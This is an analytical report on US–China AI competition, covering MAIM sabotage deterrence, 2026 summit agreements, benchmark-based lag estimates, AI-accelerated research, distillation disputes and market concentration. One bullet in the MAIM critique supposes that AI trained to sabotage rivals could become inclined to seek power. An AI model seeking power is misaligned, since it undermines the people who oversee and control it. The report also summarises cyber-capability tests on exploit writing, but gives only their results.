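Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that countries could rely on threats instead of trust. In their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that states would sabotage any rival project that seemed to be heading for superintelligence. States might start with covert sabotage and move on to open cyberattacks, with bombing as a last resort. If every major power expected this, none would start such a project.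 The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It would make racing alone unattractive, because the lone racer would probably lose its data centres before it gained any advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study but give several reasons why it might fail:

- Sabotage would probably delay superintelligence, not prevent it. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms and chips, so developers would eventually need fewer large data centres that a rival could attack.
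- Companies could use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their security. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a superintelligence there.
- Every important decision-maker would have to know that crossing the line invites an attack. The line is also hard to draw, because AI keeps changing in a way that a nuclear weapon does not.
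- Countries might train AI to defend them against rivals and sabotage rival projects, which could make it more inclined to seek power.

MAIM might still give more time to make AI safer and negotiate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reach a verdict on it, partly because both MAIM and a race would raise the risk of nuclear war, and they can't tell which would raise it more.

If nuclear powers won't bomb each other's data centres, MAIM has no last resort, but racing also avoids one of its worst dangers. Opponents of racing can't easily treat an attack as likely when warning against a race and unlikely when assessing the risks of deterrence. Covert sabotage is different because a country might try it without expecting a war.

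### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. After the Washington summit, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and promised faster work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups for helping to stop disputes from escalating.

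The two countries also set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes the dialogue's subject as the risks and benefits of the technology. Despite its name, the dialogue could be about AI of any kind, because the White House said the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

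Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had also agreed on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that could cover almost anything. It also reported that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition.

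At the APEC meeting, Trump publicly opposed global rules for AI, while Xi called on the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi's statement is only weak evidence against the view that China will race whatever happens, because China is behind and so has an obvious interest in slowing the United States down. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026), and analysts told CNA that new American chip restrictions would test the improved relationship (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

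None of these measures limits how capable either country may make its AI, or lets one country inspect the other's data centres. The incident channel could stop an accident from turning into a war, which would make a race less dangerous without giving either country a reason to leave it. If the payoff for a mutual race in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final table rose from 1 to 2, each country would need to be 50% confident of the other's restraint before holding back, instead of 33%. The talks could still make restraint more likely if they gave each government more reason to believe the other would hold back.

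## Whether a lead in AI models grows or shrinks

In late 2026 the United States was probably six to nine months ahead of China in frontier models, close to its average lead since 2023. This fits poorly with the view that a lead compounds, and with the view that China has caught up. But a lead in months doesn't measure how much better the leader's models are, and Chinese developers may find it harder to stay close once AI does most of the research.

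### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead of China, as Chow recalls in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026). In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

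Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one index of capability. The Chinese model R1 scored 139, about three points below o1, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. By December 2025 the best Chinese model scored 145 and the best American one 154, so the gap had grown to about nine points. From 2023 until then, every model that topped the index was American. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven months on average.

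The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI for the US government, has reached similar results. CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, was the best Chinese model at the time but still behind the leading American ones. The following spring, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was eight months behind, at about the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. DeepSeek itself put the lag at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

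Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, came closer. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it took first place in a ranking of front-end coding (building the parts of websites and apps that users see), ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third for general ability, behind the same two models. By mid-September, newer models had pushed it down to ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

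Kimi K3 was much weaker in some fields than in others. Moonshot published its results on 35 tests, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 19 on which it beat GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Fable 5. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind the best American models at hacking. The British and American testers gave it 41 known flaws in Chrome and asked it to write attacks that exploited them. It never gained full control, while the best American models did so on about 20. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

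Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, measures the gap between US and Chinese AI models' scores as a percentage. The gap averaged 10–15% in the year before June 2026, when it fell to 6%, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

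| Date | Comparison | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | R1 and o1 on Epoch AI's index | 3 points |
| December 2025 | Best models from each country on the same index | 9 points |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in CAISI's tests | 8 months |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, reported by ChinaTechNews | 6% |
| September 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, reported by China Daily | 3% |
| November 2026 | Estimate by the analyst Dan Wang | 6–9 months |

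Estimates differ even on whether the lead is growing or shrinking. Britain's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But Edwards and Emberson (2026) of Epoch AI found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the lag had grown slightly, from three months to four. They published in May, before Kimi K3 was released.

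### How a 3% gap can hide an eight-month lag

A gap in test scores depends heavily on how hard the tests are. CAISI gave the same tests to DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% | 6 |
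| Abstract visual puzzles | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| Rewriting software in another programming language | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 39 |

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro look almost equal in mathematics because both answered nearly everything correctly. On the science questions, GPT-5.5 made four mistakes per hundred and DeepSeek V4 Pro made ten. Even a six-point gap like this can matter a lot near the top of the scale, since DeepSeek V4 Pro made two and a half times as many mistakes.

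CAISI gets around this problem with a method that psychologists use to compare students who sit different exams. It gives each model a capability *c* and each task a difficulty *d*, and chooses the values that best fit the results when

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(c − d))

CAISI then puts capability on a scale where every additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance. On an easier task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 almost always succeeds, so the gap is only five percentage points.

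A percentage gap can therefore shrink while the difference in capability stays the same. If both countries' models improve equally and testers keep using the same tasks, a 43-point gap can narrow to five points. This may explain some of the fall in Bloomberg Intelligence's figure, although Chinese models probably gained ground too.

The choice of tests affects the measured gap as much as their difficulty does. On the tests DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 looked about two months behind. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw the results and included two with unpublished questions, which a company can't train its model to answer. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs America's export controls, but fixing the list in advance left it less room to favour American models.

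The lead can also be measured in months, as the time since an American model first reached the Chinese model's current level. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score in November 2025, so the lag was five months. The gap to the best American model was six points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to nearly eight points but hardly changed the lag.

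Neither figure is precise. Epoch's range of uncertainty for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the range covers about nine months of progress. A ranking is even less informative, because Kimi K3 could fall from third place to ninth whether several models overtook it narrowly or by a wide margin.

All these comparisons leave out models that companies haven't released. In April 2026, when CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, Anthropic was letting only selected partners use Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI's trend lines include only public models, so they leave out part of the American lead. If American companies release their best models three months after finishing them, and Chinese companies release theirs at once, a public lag of seven months means a real lag of ten. Chinese companies may have unreleased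 models too, and Anthropic thinks they are starting to keep their best work proprietary.

### Why followers can catch up cheaply

Repeating a discovery costs less than making it. If a company tries ten methods at equal cost and only one works, a rival that learns which one can get the same result for a tenth of the cost. R1 is an example of a fast follower, since OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models worked. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes that later model as a successful effort by a company with far fewer resources than OpenAI or Anthropic to scale up known methods.

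Reaching a given level of ability takes less training compute over time. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, and that training Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, took about a fifth as many. Kimi K2 Thinking still scored 19 points higher on Epoch's index. Better algorithms and training data made up for the smaller amount of compute.

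Companies spread some of these improvements by publishing them. Open-weight models spread even more, because other developers can study and build on them. Most of the leading ones are Chinese, and although they are just as available to Americans, they help Chinese companies catch up with one another. This may be one reason so many Chinese companies build strong models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts the three companies that compete at the American frontier with dozens in China, including the food-delivery company Meituan.

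Gul argues that China has so many developers that it has no single point of failure. If DeepSeek fails, Moonshot or Alibaba may still succeed. But dozens of companies have to share a limited supply of chips. Suppose China had one unit of compute for every seven in the United States, and each country's supply were split equally among its companies. With ten Chinese companies and three American ones, each American company would have about 23 times as much compute as each Chinese one.

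Distillation is the most disputed way to catch up. A developer sends a stronger model large numbers of questions, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to give similar ones, so it doesn't have to produce all the training data itself. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies, which it doesn't sell to, of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil its models. A developer still needs a fair amount of compute to learn from the answers, and it can't distil a model it has no way to use.

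On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended the practice as a standard technique. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) likewise calls it a "widely accepted industry technique". Distillation is not illegal in itself, and companies often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

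It is unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Kimi K3's weakness at hacking fits the American view, because American companies block their public models from giving much help with cyberattacks, which leaves fewer good answers to copy. But Moonshot could also have put less effort into hacking than into writing code.

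Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them, especially of failed experiments, which companies rarely publish. Spies can steal the same knowledge or a model's weights. Stolen weights give a company the model itself, rather than the imperfect imitation it would get through distillation. A thief who steals one model catches up completely, but falls behind again when the victim builds the next one. To stay level, the thief has to keep stealing or learn how the victim made the model.

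tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models as research tools. They care about the difference because they want American companies to slow down. If most of China's progress were homegrown, it would continue during an American slowdown and the gap would close. If much of it came from the United States, China would slow down too.

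Followers can use these methods to approach the frontier but not, on their own, to pass it, because a country can't copy a model that nobody has built yet. This may explain why Chinese developers have stayed close for years without taking the overall lead on Epoch's index. To overtake the United States, they would need discoveries of their own, more compute or a long American pause.

### What helps the leader pull away

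The largest American advantage is in chips. Anthropic cites a projection, based on the two companies' plans, that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage could halve even if Huawei's output grew, for example if it rose by half while Nvidia's tripled.

The gap in compute between America and China is smaller than the gap between their chipmakers, because Nvidia sells to customers around the world and Chinese companies also use American chips that they buy under licence, smuggle or rent abroad. Colin Kahl estimated in January 2026 that American companies had about seven times as much compute as Chinese ones. Anthropic cites a study estimating that the ratio could be about 11 to one if Washington tightens its export controls. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, describes China's shortage as "large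 and growing".

It is hard to tell how much Chinese AI developers rely on Chinese chips. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) repeats reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei's chips. In the same month, Anthropic cited government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips. The clearest sign of independence is that Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 only on Chinese chips, according to Gul.

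More compute doesn't always produce a better model. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, the American company xAI used about 120 times as much compute to train Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking. Grok 4 scored only two points higher, although it came out four months earlier. However, companies also need chips for experiments, not just for final training runs.

American companies also have much more money. JPMorganChase reports that they spent $490 billion on AI in 2025, and calls the American advantage in capital "overwhelming". Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reported that executives from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu warned in January 2026 that Chinese companies had too few resources to match OpenAI and its American rivals. The executives may have been seeking more government support or easier access to American chips. Six months later, Kimi K3 briefly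 made their warning look too pessimistic.

A leader can also protect its discoveries by no longer publishing its methods, refusing to sell to rivals or keeping its best model for its own staff. Rivals can't distill a model that only staff can use unless they break in. But this secrecy reduces revenue, and a company that depends on customers to pay for its chips can't keep its best products to itself for long, especially if competitors are selling models that are almost as good.

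### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). With access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of this speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

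The estimate covers one company. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and results that are easy to check, and models might improve more slowly at choosing which research to do. Outsiders also can't fully judge METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said publishing it could speed up other developers, which suggests that it sees some of its lead as knowledge a rival could use.

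OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

OpenAI's researchers decide which tasks to give the agents, so some of the improvement may come from better choices. Doubling the number of completed tasks also does not double the speed of research. If a researcher spends half the week on work an agent can do and the other half waiting for experiments, even a perfect agent can at most double that person's output. Both results show that AI is already helping with research, but only METR's estimates how much faster models are improving.

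This help also takes a lot of compute. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Companies with few chips would have to choose between running agents like these, training models and serving customers.

### How the gap can grow when the lag doesn't

As the case for a decisive win assumes, faster progress makes the same lead in months worth more. If capability doubles at a steady rate,

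ratio of capabilities = 2^(lag / doubling time)

If Chinese models trail American ones by six months, the American models are 1.4 times as capable when capability doubles every year, and four times as capable when it doubles every three months. To keep the ratio at 1.4 at the faster pace, China would have to cut its lag to six weeks.

Something similar may already have happened on a smaller scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. If a lag stays at seven months while progress speeds up by 90%, the gap in points also grows by 90%, and measuring the lag only in months would miss that growth.

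The size of the lead then depends on whether, and when, Chinese research also speeds up. In the table's hypothetical case, the United States starts seven months ahead and progresses at twice its old speed for a year. The table gives the gap in months of American progress at the old speed.

| What happens in China | Lag after a year | Gap after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Progress doubles at the same time | 3.5 months | 7 months of progress at the old pace |
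| Progress doubles seven months later | 7 months | 14 months of progress at the old pace |
| Progress doesn't speed up | 9.5 months | 19 months of progress at the old pace |

China's progress could double at the same time if its researchers used American models, as Anthropic says they already do. A delay of seven months is more likely if they have to wait for Chinese models that are equally good at research. The last case would happen only if Chinese companies lacked the chips to run enough AI researchers, or if American companies made discoveries that outsiders could not copy.

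### Whether the past is a guide to automated research

Chinese companies kept up while people did most of the research, and skilled people are one of China's strengths. Anthropic acknowledges that Chinese companies have "world-class" talent. If AI takes over the research, China could run about a seventh as many copies of an equally good AI researcher as America, because it has a seventh of the compute.

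China would not necessarily progress at a seventh of the speed. In the *AI 2027* scenario, for example, tens of thousands of extra coders only quadruple the pace of algorithmic progress. But AI researchers would also need compute for their experiments, so a shortage of chips would limit both how many of them China could run and how many experiments they could do.

American companies might also become more secretive. Followers have copied models that anyone could buy access to, and methods that rivals published or departing employees knew. If an AI can invent better training methods, its owner may gain more from using it for research than from selling access to it. If the owner kept it private, Chinese developers couldn't distil it, and fewer people would know enough to take its discoveries elsewhere.

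Followers could still keep up. A better algorithm is just as easy to copy when an AI discovers it as when a person does, and a stolen AI model that does research could start working for its new owner at once. Rivals would also catch up if the leader reached a limit on further progress.

The usual measurements would be slow to show which of these is happening. If American progress doubled in speed and Chinese progress didn't change, the lag would grow from seven months to only nine and a half in the first year, even though the gap in capability would almost triple. A lag of that length is well within the range of four to 14 months that Epoch recorded between 2023 and 2025, when neither country was pulling away for good. The steady lag of recent years therefore doesn't rule out that the United States has already begun to pull away, and METR's estimate is a reason to take the possibility seriously.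 Clearer evidence would have to come from inside the companies, from the pace of their research and the quality of their unreleased models.

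## Whether the world market for AI goes to one country

Having the best model doesn't guarantee having the most customers. OpenRouter is an American service that lets developers use models from many companies. Figures in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) imply that Chinese models handled at least 53% of its tokens in the week to 22 November, although the best American models were months ahead. But according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), nearly three-quarters of the money customers spent there went to closed models, the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

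A market can also go to one country without going to one company. If five American companies divided the world's customers equally, they might compete hard on price, but the United States would still have the whole market.

### What makes a market tip

A market tips when a small lead in customers keeps growing until one supplier has nearly all of them. One cause is economies of scale. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion do, so

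cost per task = training cost / number of tasks + cost of running the model once

Suppose training a model costs $5 billion and each task costs 10 cents to run. A company that handles 10 billion tasks spends 60 cents on each, including training, while a rival that handles half as many spends $1.10. If each task instead costs $1 to run, they spend $1.50 and $2, so the smaller company's disadvantage is proportionally smaller.

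Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several can. They assumed high training costs and low running costs, but running costs matter more now that AI agents do much of the work. In October 2026, the average request from an agent on OpenRouter contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person.

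Network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it, can also tip a market. Imagine two suppliers that charge the same price. Let *b* be how much more a buyer would pay for a product that everyone uses than for one that nobody uses. Let *t* be how much more the most committed buyers would pay for their favourite supplier for other reasons, such as its language or nationality, with everyone else's preferences falling evenly in between. If a supplier's lead is its share above one half, then each time buyers reconsider,

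new lead = old lead × b / t

If *b* is half of *t*, a supplier's 55% market share falls to 52.5%, then to about 51%. If *b* is twice *t*, the same share rises to 60%, 70%, 90%, and finally 100%. A government's wish to avoid depending on foreigners increases *t*, so it can keep a market divided even when network effects are fairly strong.

Switching costs help a supplier keep its customers but don't help it win new ones, and much of the demand for AI is new. OpenRouter handled 25 times as many tokens in the year to November 2026 as in the year before.

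Data from users can help a supplier improve its product and so attract more users. Vipra and Korinek counted this among the network effects of AI models, which they considered minor compared with economies of scale. All these forces vary between the layers of the AI stack:

| | Chips | Cloud services | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economies of scale | Very strong, because design and factories cost billions | Strong, but several companies are large enough | Strong in training, weaker in running | Usually weaker |
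| Network effects | Strong, because programmers write for popular chips | Weak | Weak | Strong where users share their work |
| Switching costs | High | High, because moving data and systems is slow | Often low | Moderate, because users have habits and stored work |
| Data from users | Little help | Little help | Some help | Often a large help |
| What keeps the market divided | Export controls and China's own chips | Demand for local control of data | Open weights and price competition | Local languages, laws and customs |

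### Chips and cloud services

Chips come closest to winner-take-all. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, in early 2024. They add that other steps in making chips also have near-monopolists. Some of these are outside the United States, including TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures Nvidia's best chips, and ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

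Politics is now dividing this market more than competition is. Both governments restrict sales of American chips to China, so American designers could keep almost all the customers outside China while Huawei and other local companies take most of those inside it. The United States could then meet Sacks's test for winning, 80% of the world's compute, although neither country would have the whole market.

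Cloud companies rent out computing power from their data centres. Google, Microsoft and Amazon together have more than half of the world market for cloud infrastructure, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. This gives the United States a large lead, although no single company has won the market. Customers unhappy with one American supplier can move to another, so competition between the three companies doesn't by itself reduce the American share.

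It is easier to start a service that runs other companies' models. The number of companies doing this through OpenRouter rose from 78 to 131 in a year. Anyone with enough chips can offer an open-weight model, so the company that trained it often competes with others selling access to it.

These differences make a single figure for a country's share of "the AI market" hard to interpret. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a national figure may not match any market in which buyers choose between suppliers. Shapiro also notes that a company may have a large share because it is efficient. A better test of power is what customers could do if the supplier doubled its price or refused to serve them. Most buyers of Nvidia's chips would have few good alternatives, whereas many users of AI models could switch.

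### Why the market for models hasn't tipped

In 2023, it looked as if one company might come to dominate the market for AI models. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals, and OpenAI and its partner Microsoft together had 69% of the generative AI market at the end of the year. But by September 2024, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4. One of them was xAI, which reached third place in a popular ranking within 17 months of its founding.

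Korinek and Vipra describe the AI market as close to Bertrand competition, in which companies with similar products undercut each other until prices barely cover the cost of supplying one more customer. OpenAI cut the price of generating text by 92% in less than 18 months. Korinek and Vipra still thought economies of scale might concentrate the market later.

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and five equal suppliers score 2,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that the index for companies selling access to language models fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly like going from two equal suppliers to five. The index measures concentration among companies, not countries, so it would be the same if every company were American.

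The same paper found that competition has affected cheap models much more than expensive ones. Prices halved about every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Prices of the best models showed no clear trend, partly because companies charged far more for reasoning models.

The average price of a token on OpenRouter fell by 84% between early January and late November 2026, but the prices of individual models fell less. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same data, attributes 33% of the decline to reusing text that models had already processed and 16% to customers sending models more text relative to what the models wrote. Both kinds of input cost less than new output. Another 28% came from customers moving to cheaper open-weight models.

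Open-weight models handled 31% of OpenRouter's tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Seven of the ten most-used developers of open-weight models were Chinese, and those seven accounted for 83% of open-weight tokens. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers already accounted for about 17% of downloads of open models from the website Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers.

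China's position looks stronger when measured by tokens than by spending. Judging by closed models' share of spending, their users paid roughly eight to ten times as much per token as users of open-weight models. Yicai Global likewise concludes that non-Chinese models remain highly competitive for high-value paid work, and that Chinese companies struggle to turn traffic into revenue.

OpenRouter's customers aren't typical either. The figures leave out traffic that goes directly to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as consumer apps and models that businesses run on their own computers. They also overrepresent people who like to switch models, because OpenRouter makes switching easy. The rise in Chinese models' share is good evidence that many developers will change suppliers, but not that China supplies half of the world's AI.

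### What the leading companies earn

Anthropic's accounts suggest that a company can sell a lot of AI without earning a monopolist's profits. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million, about 3% of revenue, after an operating profit in the previous quarter. Its net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge that had little to do with running its models.

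A company that expects a larger market later may choose to spend everything it earns, so a small operating loss doesn't prove that competition is holding prices down. Anthropic's spending commitments suggest that it expects a larger market. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that it has promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Of that, $70 billion is due within 12 months, which is slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate, so Anthropic needs more growth or more money from investors.

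Spending on this scale makes it hard for new companies to reach the frontier. Economists have long known that when a product's quality depends on upfront spending, a larger market may lead existing companies to spend more instead of making room for new ones. The best models could therefore come from three or four suppliers for a long time. If all of them were American, one country would hold the expensive end of the market, but the cheap end would remain open.

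A report by the chairmen of two committees, including the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), found that leading Chinese developers were also losing heavily and relying on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. This support lets them charge prices that American companies struggle to match, but the low prices may not last, because the government could spend the money elsewhere.

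### How easily customers can switch

The committees' investigation, published on 20 November 2026, provides rare evidence from inside companies. The two Republican chairmen concluded that American businesses chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. They found no American open-weight model with the same combination. They wanted to warn against this trend, so they had no reason to exaggerate how easily companies could abandon Chinese models.

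The food-delivery company DoorDash had used 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It told US lawmakers that it could stop using most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but it estimated that replacing one, which was part of a larger system, would take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb used versions of Alibaba's Qwen for a customer assistant and to summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

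Switching costs therefore depend on how a company uses a model. A company that uses one to summarize text can send the same requests to another model, though someone should check the quality of the answers. A company that has trained a model on its own data and adjusted other software to work with it has more work to repeat. Agents may increase these costs if businesses come to rely on how one model behaves across hundreds of tasks.

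Applications are usually harder to replace than the models behind them. Anysphere, an American company, built the Composer 2 model for its coding product Cursor on a Chinese model from Moonshot, and this became public only when an outside developer identified the Chinese model. Cursor's users dealt with Anysphere and didn't need to know about Moonshot, so if Anysphere changed the model, they might notice only that the product worked better or worse. The company that owns a popular application can therefore make model developers compete for its business.

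This gives the United States a way to keep customers even if the underlying models become cheap and interchangeable. It gives China the same opportunity at home and in countries where its applications are popular. Network effects could lead one supplier to dominate the market for a particular kind of application, such as one that colleagues use to share work, but the leader in office software need not also lead in education or medicine.

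### American and Chinese exports

The US government has tried to sell the whole AI stack as one product. Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 to help ensure that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide", as CyberScoop reported. Companies had to form consortia and offer packages that included hardware, data, models, security and applications. They submitted 78 applications, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

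The US AI export program drew 78 applications, three times as many as officials had expected. In IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), David Fogel of the Commerce Department called the contest with China "a race America has to win". Officials also said they had too few staff for the diplomatic work required.

On 16 November 2026, the department named the first 33 consortia. Stan (2026) explains in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers. The consortia also get faster export-control reviews and priority when officials refer projects for federal financing. These benefits could help them win contracts but don't guarantee any. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for help with single deals that don't cover the full stack. This should suit buyers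 who want American chips but prefer a local application or a Chinese model.

The largest named American deals involve Gulf states. Under an agreement announced on 23 November, Washington will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies will run. These are limits on permitted exports, so Qatar may receive fewer.

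An earlier agreement with the United Arab Emirates, from May 2025, is for a campus of AI data centres that would use five gigawatts of power. According to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 is to lead the project with American partners, and the first data centre is to be one gigawatt. Both Gulf states are buying American technology while developing their own companies, so demand for national control can affect who runs the data centres without reducing America's share of the chips.

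China's exports are harder to count because a foreign company can download a model without signing a contract or paying anyone. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. One of the clearest cases abroad is AI Singapore, a government-backed programme that makes language models for Southeast Asia. In November 2025 it released a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, after basing earlier ones on models from Google and Meta.

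Chinese chips have had less success abroad. In May 2025, Bloomberg reported that a Malaysian deputy minister had announced plans to use 3,000 Huawei AI chips, and that the deputy minister's office soon withdrew the statement. Huawei has few chips to spare while Chinese developers are short of compute, and foreign governments have to consider how Washington will react.

Poorer countries are the most promising market for cheap Chinese models. JPMorganChase thinks Beijing wants to set standards and gain political influence by supplying infrastructure to much of the developing world. Microsoft estimated in its report on the second half of 2025 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. As a competitor, Microsoft had little reason to overstate DeepSeek's success. But a free chatbot earns little money even when it is heavily used, and users can easily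 switch if an American company offers a better free one.

### What a country gains from market share

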